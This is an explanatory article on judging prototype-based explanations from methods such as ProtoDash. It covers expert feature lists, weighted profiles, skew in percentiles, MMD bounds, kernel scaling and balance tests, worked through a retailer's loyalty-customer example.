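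Differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in the marks, so dropping the harshest expert from a panel would do little to settle its disagreements. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 percent, and the rest depended on the particular case.

Missing context and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. These problems explain only a small part of the disagreement, but a retailer can address them cheaply by telling its experts exactly which customers the profile describes, over what period, and whom to compare them with.

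Experts also pick different features when they can choose freely. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study for a working group convened by the UK medicines regulator. Before seeing a model's prediction and explanation, eight clinicians assessed ten synthetic patients for heart attack risk and named the features that had influenced them most. For one high-risk patient, six clinicians put angina among their top three features, five chose diabetes and two chose weight. A list from only one clinician could easily have left out diabetes.

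### Writing down expectations before seeing the prototypes

Alattal and colleagues took the clinicians' own view first and the model's output second, and this order suits the profile check too. Suppose the prototypes are useless, and their average on each of ten unrelated features is equally likely to be above or below that of ordinary customers. An analyst who sees the results first, and then looks for two features on which the prototypes differ in the direction experts would like, has a 99 percent chance of finding them. This can happen without dishonesty, because the analyst can easily believe afterwards that they would have chosen those two features anyway.

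Experts should therefore write down the features and the expected directions before anyone shows them the prototypes, and they should do it separately. In a meeting, the first or most senior person to speak can shape everyone else's list. For the retailer, three experts' expectations about loyal customers, compared with ordinary ones, might look like this:

| Feature | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
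|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | higher | higher | higher |
| Days since last visit | lower | lower | lower |
| Average spending per visit | higher | lower | no difference |
| Share who prefer blue products | no difference | no difference | no difference |

The experts in this invented case disagree about spending per visit, perhaps because one of them thinks frequent visitors buy less each time. Any result on that row will match some expert's view, so the retailer shouldn't count it as a success. If the retailer published only the majority view, readers would not know that the experts disagreed.

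The last row is there because any method that picks very active customers will do well on a list made up entirely of features that should be high. If the prototypes also score unusually high on preference for blue, the retailer would want to know whether loyal customers really do prefer blue or something in the selection has gone wrong.

Researchers who study expert judgement have sometimes excluded features considered irrelevant and sometimes included them. The dietitians' study made every invented patient 65 years old and left out gender, on the grounds that neither age nor gender should influence priority, so it could not show whether they did. A study protocol, *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, instead planned to include variables that don't predict the outcome of treatment and to count the physicians whose judgements responded to them.

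### When the prototypes contradict the experts

One objection to expert lists is that they reward conventional belief. If loyal customers had an important but unknown habit, experts would think prototypes that revealed it were wrong and approve ones that repeated what everyone already believed.

In *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics* (2024), experts' ratings of clinical features had a similarity of 0.82 to published guidelines, where 1 means identical. Their similarity to the importance scores of a decision tree, a simple prediction model, was only 0.26 to 0.34. Experts who learned from the same guidelines will tend to share the same blind spots, so five of them provide less evidence than five independent experts. The decision tree relied partly on the year of a patient's first diagnosis, which the experts did not consider important. This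 might reflect a real change in treatment over time or only a change in how hospitals kept records, and the low similarity score can't distinguish between the two.

RFM offers an example of a surprising result that made sense. Fader and colleagues modelled how customers buy and drop out, using data on 23,570 customers of an online music shop over 78 weeks. The model gave a customer with seven repeat purchases, the last in week 35, about the same future value as one with a single repeat purchase in week 20, roughly $10 each, although marketers expect frequent buyers to be worth more. Among customers who had not bought for a long time, the most frequent buyers had the lowest estimated value.

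Someone who used to buy often and then stopped for 43 weeks has probably left for good, while an occasional buyer may just be between purchases. The formerly frequent buyer can therefore be worth less, which Fader and colleagues write might at first seem like a mistake. A profile check that listed "more purchases, more value" would have counted this result as a failure.

A plausible explanation is not enough reason to accept a surprising result either, because people can usually think of one. The music shop could test its pattern by waiting and counting what both kinds of customer buy after week 78. If the retailer's prototypes turned out to be low spenders, it could first look for errors in the data and code, then check whether the actual loyalty members are low spenders too. If they are, the prototypes were right and the experts were wrong about the members; otherwise, the prototypes represent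 the members badly on that feature.

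## How should a feature profile be computed and compared?

Once a retailer has its prototypes and its experts' list of features, it needs one number for each feature and something to compare that number with. Survey researchers face the same two problems when they weight respondents to represent a larger population, and their methods apply to prototypes with little change.

### The weighted average

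Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, the paper introducing a Meta software package for weighting survey data, give the standard formula, the normalised weighted mean:

profile value = Σwx / Σw

Here x is a prototype's value on the feature, w is its weight, and Σ means adding up over all the prototypes.

Suppose three prototypes have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and made 40, 12 and 4 visits last year. Multiplying each weight by the matching number of visits and adding up gives 20 + 2.4 + 0.4 = 22.8. The weights add up to only 0.8, so this sum must be divided by 0.8 to get the weighted average, 28.5 visits. The unweighted average would be 18.7.

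ProtoDash's weights don't have to add up to one, but many people assume that weights do, so the division by total weight is easy to forget. If all three customers had made 10 visits, the raw sum would be 8 instead of the correct average of 10. Raw sums also spoil comparisons, because two sets of prototypes with identical habits but different total weights would get different sums.

Other methods scale their weights differently. In SPOT, the optimal-transport method, Gurumoorthy and colleagues force the weights to add up to one, while Sarig and colleagues scale theirs to add up to the population size. The scale makes no difference after normalisation because, as *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) notes, multiplying every weight by the same positive constant leaves the normalised estimate unchanged.

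The same formula works for yes-or-no features if the analyst codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The result is the share of the weight on prototypes with a "yes".

Missing values need more care, because software may treat them as zeros. If the third customer's visits were missing, the analyst should leave that customer out of both sums, which gives 22.4 / 0.7 = 32. Counting the missing value as zero would give 28. The report should also state how much of the weight belonged to missing values.

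Ratios such as spending per visit can be averaged in two ways. Suppose two customers have equal weight, and one came once and spent $100 while the other came 99 times and spent $990. They spent $100 and $10 per visit, which average $55. Their total spending divided by their total visits is $10.90. The first figure is an average over customers, and the second is an average over visits. Either will do, as long as the analyst computes the ratio for the comparison group the same way.

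### Effective sample size

A weighted average may depend on far fewer prototypes than the list contains. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the three customers, the measure is 0.8² / (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.64 / 0.30, or about 2.1. It would be 3 if the weights were equal, and close to 1 if one customer had nearly all the weight. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) describes it as showing how many cases a weighted analysis meaningfully includes.

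In a large set, the effective sample size can be much smaller than the number of prototypes. If 1,000 of the retailer's 1.5 million prototypes shared half of the weight equally, and the rest shared the other half equally, the effective sample size would be about 4,000. Gurumoorthy and colleagues don't report this figure for the retail study, so we don't know whether the retail averages describe the habits of a million people or a few thousand.

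Survey researchers also use the effective sample size to estimate a margin of error, but this use doesn't carry over to prototypes. Sarig and colleagues explain that it assumes the observations are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the weights are fixed and unrelated to the feature. Most of these assumptions don't hold for prototypes. In the example, the weights rise with the number of visits, and an algorithm picked the customers on purpose. For prototypes, the effective sample size is best read as a measure of how concentrated the weights are.

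### Why a high percentile can mislead

Gurumoorthy and colleagues reported their retail averages as percentiles of the regular customers, with visits in the top 1 percent and spending in the top 2 percent. Percentiles are easy to understand, but the percentile of an average behaves oddly when a few people have very large values.

A hypothetical shop has 100 customers. Ninety spend $50 a year, nine spend $500 and one spends $20,000. Total spending is $29,000, so the plain average of all customers, with no selection, is $290, which is more than 90 of them spend.

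A tiny difference can produce an extreme percentile. If 99 customers visit once and one visits twice, the average is 1.01 visits, which is higher than the visit counts of 99 percent of customers.

We can estimate how much of the retail result skew alone could explain by using the lognormal distribution, a common model for spending in which the logarithm of spending follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that bell curve, σ, determines how skewed the spending is. If the bell curve is centred on μ, the median customer spends e^μ and the average is e^(μ + σ²/2). On the logarithmic scale, the average is therefore σ²/2 above the centre, or σ/2 standard deviations. The share of customers who spend less than the average is Φ(σ/2), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre.

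The plain average reaches the top 2 percent only if σ is at least 4.1, and the top 1 percent only if σ is at least 4.65. We can check whether such values are realistic by looking at the share of sales that comes from the top fifth of customers, which is Φ(σ − 0.84) in this model.

*The Pareto rule in marketing revisited* (2019) examined this share at 339 listed companies outside packaged consumer goods and found that it was 68 percent at companies without subscriptions and 59 percent at those with them. Earlier research had found 73 percent for packaged goods. In *Marketing's 60/20 Pareto Law*, Sharp, Romaniuk and Graham (2019) put the typical share for a brand at not much more than half.

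| Share of sales from the top fifth | σ | Customers below the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 1.07 | 70% |
| 68% | 1.31 | 74% |
| 73% | 1.45 | 77% |
| 80% | 1.68 | 80% |
| over 99.9% | 4.65 | 99% |

At realistic levels of skew, the plain average is higher than what 70 to 80 percent of customers spend, not 98 or 99 percent. In the last row, the top 1 percent of customers would account for 99 percent of all spending, which is hard to believe of a large shop.

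The lognormal model doesn't fit every business. *HT-GNN* (2026) found that it did not hold for customer value on Baidu's advertising platform. *CC-OR-Net* (2026) describes customer value as having a huge peak at zero, a long tail and a few very heavy spenders. Wang, Liu and Miao (2019), in *A Deep Probabilistic Model for Customer Lifetime Value Prediction*, handle the peak by combining a point mass at zero with a lognormal distribution for the remaining customers.

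Such a cluster of customers who spent nothing raises the average's percentile. If 90 percent of regular customers spent nothing and the rest followed the lognormal with σ = 1.31, the plain average would be higher than what 91 percent of customers spent. For the average to reach the top 2 percent, about 98 percent of them would need to have spent nothing. Gurumoorthy and colleagues don't report the proportion who spent nothing, but skew alone probably doesn't explain their result.

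Skew could still have made the typical prototype look more unusual than it was. With σ = 1.31, an average in the top 2 percent is a little over six times the plain average. A group made up mostly of ordinary shoppers could reach that level, with 85 percent of its weight on customers picked at random and the other 15 percent on customers from the top one in a thousand.

A simple remedy is to reverse the order of the calculation. The analyst first converts each prototype's spending into a percentile among regular customers, giving tied customers the middle of their shared range, and then takes the weighted average of the percentiles. The mixed group just described would score about 57, compared with 50 for a purely random one, so an analyst would not mistake it for a group of big spenders.

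### Choosing the comparison

Suppose loyalty members average 30 visits a year, with a standard deviation of 15, and regular customers average six. The prototypes are the three customers from the first example, who average 28.5 visits. The other figures in this table are also invented.

| Group | Average visits | Distance from members, in standard deviations | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
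| Loyalty members (the target group) | 30 | 0 | Do the prototypes represent the members? |
| The three prototypes, weighted | 28.5 | 0.1 | |
| The same three, equally weighted | 18.7 | 0.8 | Do the weights help? |
| Three random customers with fitted weights | 14 | 1.1 | Does the choice of customers help? |
| All regular customers (the source group) | 6 | 1.6 | Do the prototypes differ from the group they came from? |
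| The three most frequent visitors | 210 | 12 | Would a simple sort do as well? |

The comparison with the target group matters most because the prototypes are supposed to represent it. The source group provides a scale for judging how large a gap is. A gap of 1.5 visits between prototypes and members is small when regular customers are 24 visits away, but it would be large if they were only two visits away.

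If the target and source groups are the same, as when ten respondents summarise a whole survey, these two comparisons become one. The prototypes should then be average on every feature, so an extreme percentile is a bad sign.

The random baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because fitting the weights shifts weight towards the random customers who resemble the members. That is part of what ProtoDash does, and with a million random customers to choose from, the fitting could achieve a large part of it. A single random set may match the members unusually well or badly by chance, so the analyst should draw many sets, perhaps 1,000, and count how many come as close to the members as the real prototypes do.

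Equal weights can serve as a baseline in two ways. Weighting ProtoDash's prototypes equally shows what its weights contribute to this profile. This is not a fair test of equal weighting as a method, because ProtoDash selected those customers to be used with its weights. For a fair test, the analyst should use prototypes from MMD-critic, which selects examples to be weighted equally.

Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested the weights on the handwritten digits in another way, by picking two or three times as many prototypes as they needed and keeping only those with the largest weights. More of these prototypes showed the target digit than when they picked the required number directly, so the weights carried information.

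The simple sort shows that a group can have high values and still be unrepresentative. The three most frequent visitors would have higher percentiles than every other group in the table, but they represent the loyalty members worst, at 12 standard deviations away.

A stronger baseline would be to select regular customers only by how closely their visits match the members' visits. This group would match almost perfectly on visits by construction, so the comparison has to use a different feature, such as spending per visit. If the group also comes close to the members on spending per visit, the more elaborate kernel has added little on that feature.

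All these figures should cover the same period. Sharp and colleagues found that, even for stable brands, half of the buyers in the heaviest fifth one year are not in it the next. Comparing one group's habits in 2016 with another's in 2017 would mix this turnover with any real difference between the groups.

### How large is the gap?

The distances in the table are absolute standardised mean differences. Sarig and colleagues define the measure as the gap between two averages divided by a standard deviation, and in their package they use the standard deviation of the target group:

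standardised difference = |prototypes' average − target group's average| / target group's standard deviation

For the weighted prototypes this is |28.5 − 30| / 15 = 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation puts visits, dollars and minutes on the same scale, so the analyst can see which features match badly.

Sarig and colleagues also list the measure's weaknesses. It is sensitive to extreme values, it cannot detect differences in the shape of two distributions, and there is no universal rule for when 0.1 is small.

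The shop with 100 customers shows how severe the first weakness can be. Suppose those customers are the target group. The one customer who spends $20,000 raises the standard deviation to about $1,985. Prototypes who all spend $50 are $240 below the average, a standardised difference of 0.12. Prototypes who all spend $500 are $210 above it, a difference of 0.11. Both look like good matches, although the second group spends ten times as much as the first. Taking logarithms of spending before computing the difference largely solves this. If some customers spend nothing, the analyst can first add one dollar to every value, because zero has no logarithm.

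The median is less sensitive to extreme values. To find a weighted median, the analyst sorts the prototypes by value and adds up their weights until the sum reaches half the total weight. In the visits example, half the total is 0.4. The customer with 4 visits brings the running total to 0.1, the one with 12 to 0.3 and the one with 40 to 0.8, so the weighted median is 40. The example also shows the median's drawback in small sets, which is that if one prototype has more than half the weight, its value is the median whatever the others are like.

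The profile should list spread separately, as the weighted standard deviation, which is the square root of Σw(x − m)² / Σw, where m is the weighted average. For the three customers it is 15.0 visits, the same as for the members. But a small set of prototypes may be less spread out than its target group, because each prototype represents people who differ somewhat from it.

### When the averages match but the customers don't

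Suppose every loyalty member visits about 20 times a year and spends about $1,000. One of two equally weighted prototypes has 35 visits and $100 in spending, and the other has 5 visits and $1,900. Their profile averages 20 visits and $1,000, which matches the members on both features even though neither prototype resembles a typical member. Comparing the spread of each feature would reveal the problem, because the prototypes vary far more than the members do.

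Two groups can also have the same average and spread but different distributions. *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (Linden, 2026) gives a real example from the records of 4,642 mothers, 864 of whom smoked during pregnancy. Weighting reduced the standardised difference in age between smokers and non-smokers from 0.300 to 0.041, and the ratio of their variances was 1.077, close to the ideal of 1. By the usual standards, the two groups matched on age. But the share of mothers below a certain age in the mid-20s still differed by 30 percentage points between the groups.

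That last figure is the weighted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For every possible number of visits, the analyst compares the share of members at or below that number with the share of the prototypes' weight at or below it. The statistic is the largest of these gaps. The Anderson–Darling statistic combines the gaps at all values and gives more influence to those in the tails, where a retailer's best customers are.

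In one set of Linden's simulations, with 4,000 observations and weights unrelated to the groups, the Anderson–Darling test detected a difference in the tails 91 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. When the weights came from a fitted model, as prototype weights do, Anderson–Darling still detected the difference more often, but by a smaller margin.

All these statistics describe one feature at a time, so they can miss differences in how features combine. Suppose half the members make 5 visits and spend $100, and the other half make 35 visits and spend $1,900. The two prototypes are as before, one with 5 visits and $1,900 and the other with 35 visits and $100. The averages, medians, spreads and entire distributions now match exactly for both features. But no member resembles either prototype, because members who visit more spend more, while the prototype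 with more visits has lower spending.

Survey researchers know this problem from raking, which adjusts weights until a sample matches the population on age, then sex, then education, and so on. Sarig and colleagues warn that a raked sample may match the population on each feature separately but not on combinations of features, and they advise against using it to draw conclusions about a subgroup such as young adults.

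One solution is to add spending per visit as a feature. Members spend $20 or about $54, an average of $37, whereas the prototypes spend $380 and about $3, an average of $191. The correlation between visits and spending would also show the mismatch, since it is positive for the members and negative for the prototypes. However, ten features make 45 pairs to examine, and some patterns involve three or more features.

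It is often easier to check directly whether the members have a prototype near them. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProtoScore, a set of tests for neural networks that classify cases by comparing them with prototypes. One test checks this by dividing the data into clusters and counting a cluster as covered if some prototype is closer to its centre than the cluster's members are on average. The score is the proportion of clusters covered.

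Monke and colleagues applied the tests to models of heartbeat recordings. Three of the five models that used one method scored a perfect 1.00 on whether a prototype gets the same prediction as the cases it represents, but 0.00 on coverage. Their prototypes were in the right class but were not typical of any cluster in it.

A retailer could run the coverage check on its expert features, after putting them on a common scale so that dollar amounts don't outweigh visit counts. The example with two kinds of member has two clusters, and neither prototype is near the centre of either cluster, so the score is zero.

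### How stable is the profile?

ProtoDash always gives the same result for the same data, so running it twice doesn't show how uncertain the profile is. The uncertainty comes from the data, because if slightly different people had joined the loyalty programme, ProtoDash might have selected different prototypes and the profile might have changed.

The bootstrap, a standard resampling method, estimates by how much:

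1. Draw a new target group from the real one, at random and with replacement, so that some members appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the source group if it is only a sample of the customers.
2. Run the selection again from the beginning, including the weights.
3. Compute the new prototypes' profile and subtract the new target group's average on each feature.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.

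The second step takes a lot of computing. Sarig and colleagues note that formulas which treat weights as fixed leave out the variability from estimating them, and that the bootstrap is more accurate but takes more computing. Keeping the original prototypes and weights and resampling only the averages would be faster, but would leave out the same variability. With 1.5 million prototypes, a retailer may have to run the full procedure on smaller samples, which will tend to overstate the uncertainty.

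Refitting the weights can make a test against a random baseline unreliable. A common way to test whether two groups differ is to shuffle the group labels many times and count how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. Linden simulated this test with weights from a fitted model. Refitting the weights after every shuffle produced false alarms up to 46 percent of the time in a test designed to produce them 5 percent of the time. The refitted weights were almost equal, so the shuffled groups varied less than the real ones, and ordinary gaps looked unusually large. Keeping the original weights fixed held false alarms below 5 percent.

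Random picks with fitted weights could have the same fault. If 1,000 random sets each have an effective sample size of 50 and the real prototypes have one of 5, the random averages will cluster more tightly than they should, and the real profile will look more exceptional than it is. The analyst should report the effective sample size for both.

Settings can matter as much as data. An analyst who picks ten prototypes with one kernel width should also try five and twenty prototypes, and a wider and a narrower kernel. The prototypes will probably change, which is harmless if ProtoDash has only replaced customers with very similar ones. But if average visits drop from 28 to 12 when the kernel width changes by a fifth, the profile depends more on the analyst's settings than on the loyalty members.

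## How much of the agreement comes from the selection method itself?

Suppose a retailer uses ProtoDash to find ordinary customers who resemble its loyalty members, and the kernel includes the number of visits. The prototypes visit about as often as the members do, and the experts approve. But ProtoDash chose these customers partly because they resemble the members on visits, so the match mainly shows that the software worked. If the data had included the last two digits of each customer's phone number, the prototypes would have tended to match the members' average on those too.

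This built-in match is close for some features' averages and loose or almost absent for others. The mathematics of MMD gives a fair idea of which averages ProtoDash will match closely.

### A limit on the gap

With a kernel, we can picture every example x as an arrow φ(x) in an abstract space. The similarity of two examples is the inner product of their arrows, written ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩. The rules in the definition of MMD, which assign a number to every example, are arrows in the same space. The length of a rule's arrow is its norm, ‖f‖, and MMD considers only rules with a norm of at most 1. (The *ProtoDash* preprint leaves this cap out of its definition, though its formula for the squared distance depends on it.)

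The limit follows in four steps:

1. The value of a rule f for an example x is ⟨f, φ(x)⟩.
2. The prototypes' weighted sum of f is therefore ⟨f, p⟩, where p is the weighted sum of their arrows. The target group's average of f is ⟨f, t⟩, where t is the average of the members' arrows.
3. The gap between the two is ⟨f, p − t⟩, and the length of p − t is the MMD.
4. The inner product of two arrows is never larger than the product of their lengths.

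So for every f in the kernel's function space:

|prototypes' weighted sum of f − target group's average of f| ≤ ‖f‖ × MMD

*Super-Samples from Kernel Herding* (2012) calls this the Koksma–Hlawka inequality. *On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms* (2012) applies the same reasoning to weighted points.

The two customers from the worked example of ProtoDash show how tight the limit is. They have a similarity of 0.5, and the target group is 60 percent like customer 1 and 40 percent like customer 2. If they visit 10 and 20 times a month, the group averages 14 visits. For two examples with similarity s and values a and b, the smallest norm of a function that takes those values is given by:

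‖f‖² = (a² + b² − 2sab) / (1 − s²)

In this example, the squared norm is (100 + 400 − 200) / 0.75 = 400, so the norm is 20. With a weight of 0.5 on each customer, the MMD is 0.1 and the limit is 20 × 0.1 = 2 visits. The prototypes average 15 visits, so the actual gap is 1 visit. With customer 1 alone at a weight of 0.8, the MMD is about 0.35 and the limit is 6.9 visits. The weighted sum is 8 visits, so the actual gap is 6 visits.

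The limit on the gap depends on the MMD, but ProtoDash works with the squared MMD. For customer 1 alone, the squared MMD is 0.12, and multiplying it by 20 would give a limit of 2.4 visits when the real gap is 6. An analyst who has only the score l(w) must compute the squared MMD, which is the average similarity within the target group minus 2l(w), and then take its square root. Because of the square root, making the squared MMD 100 times smaller makes the limit only 10 times smaller.

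The limit also applies to the weighted sum, but a feature profile divides that sum by the total weight. For the limit to cover the profile, the analyst has to rescale the weights to add up to one and recompute the MMD. For customer 1 alone, this gives an MMD of 0.4 and a limit of 8 visits. The profile value is 10, 4 below the group's average.

When prototypes beat a random sample on the input features, that is also partly due to the selection method. Kernel herding is a related method that also picks examples one at a time to reduce the MMD. *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding* reports that, under certain conditions, a random sample needs on the order of n² examples to match the accuracy of n herded ones. At that rate, 100 well-chosen customers could match the members' averages about as well as 10,000 random members, even if the selection revealed nothing about loyalty.

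### Why the Gaussian kernel doesn't quite cover an average

The limit holds only for functions in the kernel's function space. The Gaussian kernel's space contains no polynomials except zero, so it excludes the number of visits, which is the polynomial f(x) = x. Dette and Zhigljavsky (2021), in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problem*, credit the result about polynomials to a 2010 paper by Minh. A 2008 textbook by Steinwart and Christmann had already covered constant functions, such as f(x) = 1.

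*Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) gives a formula for the space. Every function in it is a sum of powers of x multiplied by exp(−x²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the kernel width. This factor brings the function back towards zero as x grows, so a straight line that keeps rising can't be in the space. Limiting visits to between 0 and 365 doesn't change this, because the theorem holds on any continuous range of values.

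The Gaussian space does not contain the constant function f(x) = 1, so a small MMD gives no fixed guarantee that the weights add up to nearly one. The weighted sum of this function is the total weight, and its average in the target group is 1. If the space contained the function, a small MMD would guarantee that these two values are close.

The theorem is less restrictive in practice because real data are finite. For any finite list of distinct customers, some function in the space passes exactly through their recorded visits, as one did for the two customers above, so the limit still applies with that function's norm. Dette and Zhigljavsky explain that this norm grows without bound as the data points fill in the range, but the growth can be slow. Adding a customer with 15 visits, halfway between the original two, raises the norm only from 20 to 21.4. The built-in match on averages is therefore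 real for a feature with a moderate range, even though the theorem rules out an exact constant.

Extreme values do far more damage. A Gaussian function can never exceed its own norm, so if one customer spends $20,000, the norm for spending is at least 20,000. Suppose spending is the only input for the earlier shop, where ninety customers spend $50, nine spend $500 and one spends $20,000. If the prototypes represent everyone except the top spender perfectly, their average is $91 and the shop's is $290. Yet the MMD between the prototypes and the customers is small. A result in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) implies that, with a Gaussian kernel, replacing a share ε of a group changes it by an MMD of at most 2ε, wherever the replacements lie. For one customer in 100, that is 0.02, or 0.0004 when squared. If this customer spent $2 million instead, the shop's average would be about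 $20,000, but the MMD would still be at most 0.02.

*FAST* (2025), a paper on choosing small training sets, proves a general version of this: with bounded kernels such as the Gaussian, an arbitrarily small MMD doesn't control skewness and other higher moments. Kanagawa, Barp and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies*, found the same weakness in the standard forms of a related family of distances. DEEL, the group behind the Xplique toolkit, therefore overstates the case when it says on its prototypes page that exponential kernels automatically consider all the moments of a distribution. The claim is true in the sense that an MMD of exactly zero means the distributions are identical, but ten prototypes for a million customers will never bring the MMD to zero.

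A linear kernel, by contrast, multiplies the two customers' values for each feature and adds up the products. If the weights add up to one, its MMD is zero exactly when the averages match on every input feature, and nothing else about the distributions affects it. A profile check on the inputs then only repeats the calculation that selected the prototypes.

This is easy to do by accident. In *Directly Interpretable Unsupervised Explainers*, the documentation for IBM's AIX360 toolkit, the default kernel for ProtoDash is "other", which is a linear kernel in the toolkit's code. Users must specify the Gaussian kernel if they want it. The ten prototypes from the income survey were selected with the default, using data that had a separate column for each possible answer. ProtoDash was therefore directly minimising the difference between the prototypes' share of each answer and the respondents'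 share, including the answers about savings, so one would expect at least a roughly similar spread of those answers.

### Scaling, kernel width and extra features

A very wide Gaussian kernel behaves much like a linear one. If the weights add up to one and ℓ is large compared with the distances between customers, then approximately:

squared MMD ≈ (sum of the squared gaps between averages, over all features) / ℓ²

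The sum in the formula depends heavily on the units. A gap of 5 visits adds 25, while a gap of half a minute in the average length of a visit adds 0.25 if the data are in minutes and 900 if they are in seconds. With seconds, visit length would largely determine which prototypes ProtoDash selects, and the number of visits would have little effect. Analysts usually avoid this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, but they can also set the scales deliberately, for instance by increasing the spread of the features that matter most to a model.

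A very narrow kernel causes a different problem. It treats only near-copies as similar, so a moderately different customer and a very different one both score close to zero, and ProtoDash has little basis for preferring the closer one. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) describes the consequence for statistical tests, which detect a difference in averages poorly when the kernel is too narrow for the number of features.

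Many analysts use the median rule, which sets the kernel width to the median distance between pairs of examples. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) shows that this makes the squared width about twice the total variance of all the features. Each extra feature therefore widens the kernel and reduces the influence of the others, even if it is unrelated to loyalty.

Suppose all features have a standard deviation of 1 after scaling, and two customers differ only in their visits, 10 against 20, which is two standard deviations. With D features, ℓ² is 2D and their similarity is exp(−1/D). The earlier formula then gives the norm and the limit on the gap, here for an MMD of 0.05:

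| Number of features | Similarity of the two customers | Norm for visits | Limit on the gap, in visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 28 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 72 | 3.6 |

With 100 features, the two customers are almost interchangeable under the kernel, even though one visits twice as often as the other. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) found a similar dilution in tests that compare two groups. The tests became steadily worse at detecting a difference between the groups as the researchers added features, while holding the size of the difference constant to keep the comparison fair.

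The selection method is less likely to produce a close match on visits by itself when visits are one of hundreds of input columns than when they are one of three. To judge how much of the match comes from the method, a reader needs the list of inputs, their scaling and the kernel width.

### The same match in causal inference

Researchers face almost the same problem as the retailer when they build a comparison group to estimate a treatment's effect. They weight untreated people (controls) to resemble the treated group on background features (covariates) such as age and income. They then check covariate balance, which is whether the two groups' averages now agree.

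Some of their methods use nearly the same mathematics as ProtoDash. Hazlett's *Kernel Balancing* (2016) lists each person's similarity to everyone in the data, then looks for weights that make the controls' average list equal the treated group's. If the two averages match exactly, the MMD between the groups is zero. *Permutation Weighting* (2019) traces this procedure back to kernel mean matching, a 2007 method that chooses weights to minimise the distance between two groups. The main difference is that ProtoDash also limits the number of examples.

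*Distributional Balancing with Machine Learning for Clinical Trial Augmentation Using Real-World Data* (2026) comes closer still, because it picks individual patients. The method gives each possible control a weight between 0 and 1 to minimise the MMD to the treated group. It then draws controls at random, favouring those who improve the balance.

In this field, researchers need good balance before going on with the analysis, and they fix the weights if balance is poor. Even with good balance, the estimated effect may be wrong, because the groups may still differ in something nobody measured. Similarly, a profile check on input features is useful for catching a badly scaled column or a kernel of the wrong width, but passing it is little evidence that the experts' features have any special connection with loyalty.

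The causal literature also explains when a match on the inputs should carry over to something outside them. According to *Data adaptive covariate balancing for causal effect estimation for high dimensional data* (2025), reducing the MMD lowers the upper limit on an estimate's bias if the average outcome, as a function of the covariates, lies in the kernel's space. For the retailer, the outcome could be spending. If spending depends smoothly on visits, pages viewed and brand preferences, prototypes that match the members on those inputs will roughly match the part of their spending that those inputs predict. They won't necessarily match the rest. For example, members might spend more than regular customers with identical habits because the programme gives them discounts.

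### Visits and spending at the retailer

The two percentages from the retail study should therefore be given different weight. Visits were one of the dataset's attributes. If all of those attributes went into the kernel, ProtoDash was selecting for regular customers who visit as often as loyalty members, so a high average was to be expected.

The *ProtoDash* preprint doesn't list total spending, the quantity to be predicted, among the attributes. This suggests that spending was not an input to the selection, which would make its position in the top 2 percent more impressive. But the preprint doesn't confirm this, and the team could have used the 2016 spending figures to choose prototypes, since that step was separate from training the prediction model. The preprint also gives no scaling for the features and reports only that cross-validation determined the kernel width, so it is hard to estimate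 even how much of the match on visits comes from the selection method itself.

If the selection method left out spending, some of the match on spending still came through its correlation with visits. To estimate roughly how strong that correlation would have to be for visits alone to explain the match, suppose that the logarithms of visits and spending both follow bell curves and that the reported percentiles describe a typical prototype. The top 1 percent begins 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and the top 2 percent begins 2.05 above it. Customers chosen only for being at the top 1 percent threshold for visits would typically reach the top 2 percent threshold for spending if the correlation between the logarithms were 2.05 / 2.33, or about 0.88.

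That correlation would be surprisingly high, because many visits to a shop's website end without a purchase. The rest may have come from other inputs, such as a taste for expensive brands, from a few very large spenders, or from spending itself, if it was an input after all.

### Tests with less built in

The retailer could find out by removing the visits column, rerunning ProtoDash with everything else unchanged, and computing the new prototypes' average visits. It should also remove close substitutes, such as the number of days with a visit, since these carry much of the same information.

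In the invented figures from the earlier comparison table, members averaged 30 visits, regular customers 6 and the prototypes 28.5. The prototypes' average was therefore 94 percent of the way from the regular customers' average to the members'. If prototypes chosen without the visits column averaged 21, they would still be 63 percent of the way there, which would indicate that the other features contain a good deal of information about how often people visit. If they averaged 7, the original match would have come almost entirely from including the column.

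This procedure tests the method more than the particular prototypes, because the second run selects different people. To test the prototypes it will use, the retailer should set aside one or two expert features from the start and never use them in the selection. It should choose these features before seeing any results, as with the experts' list.

A shuffled feature measures how much of a match the selection can produce from a meaningless column. The retailer takes the real visit counts and deals them out again at random, separately among the members and among the regular customers. Each group keeps its original average, but a customer's new number has no connection with anything else about that customer. Replacing the real column with the shuffled one also keeps the number of features the same, so it doesn't dilute the others. With invented results, the four possible runs might look like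 this:

| Visits column | Prototypes' average | Likely source of a match with the members' 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Real, used in selection | 28.5 | Matching on the column, helped by related features |
| Real, left out | 21 | Related features |
| Shuffled, used in selection | 26 | Matching on the column alone |
| Shuffled, left out | 6 | Chance or a mistake in the code |

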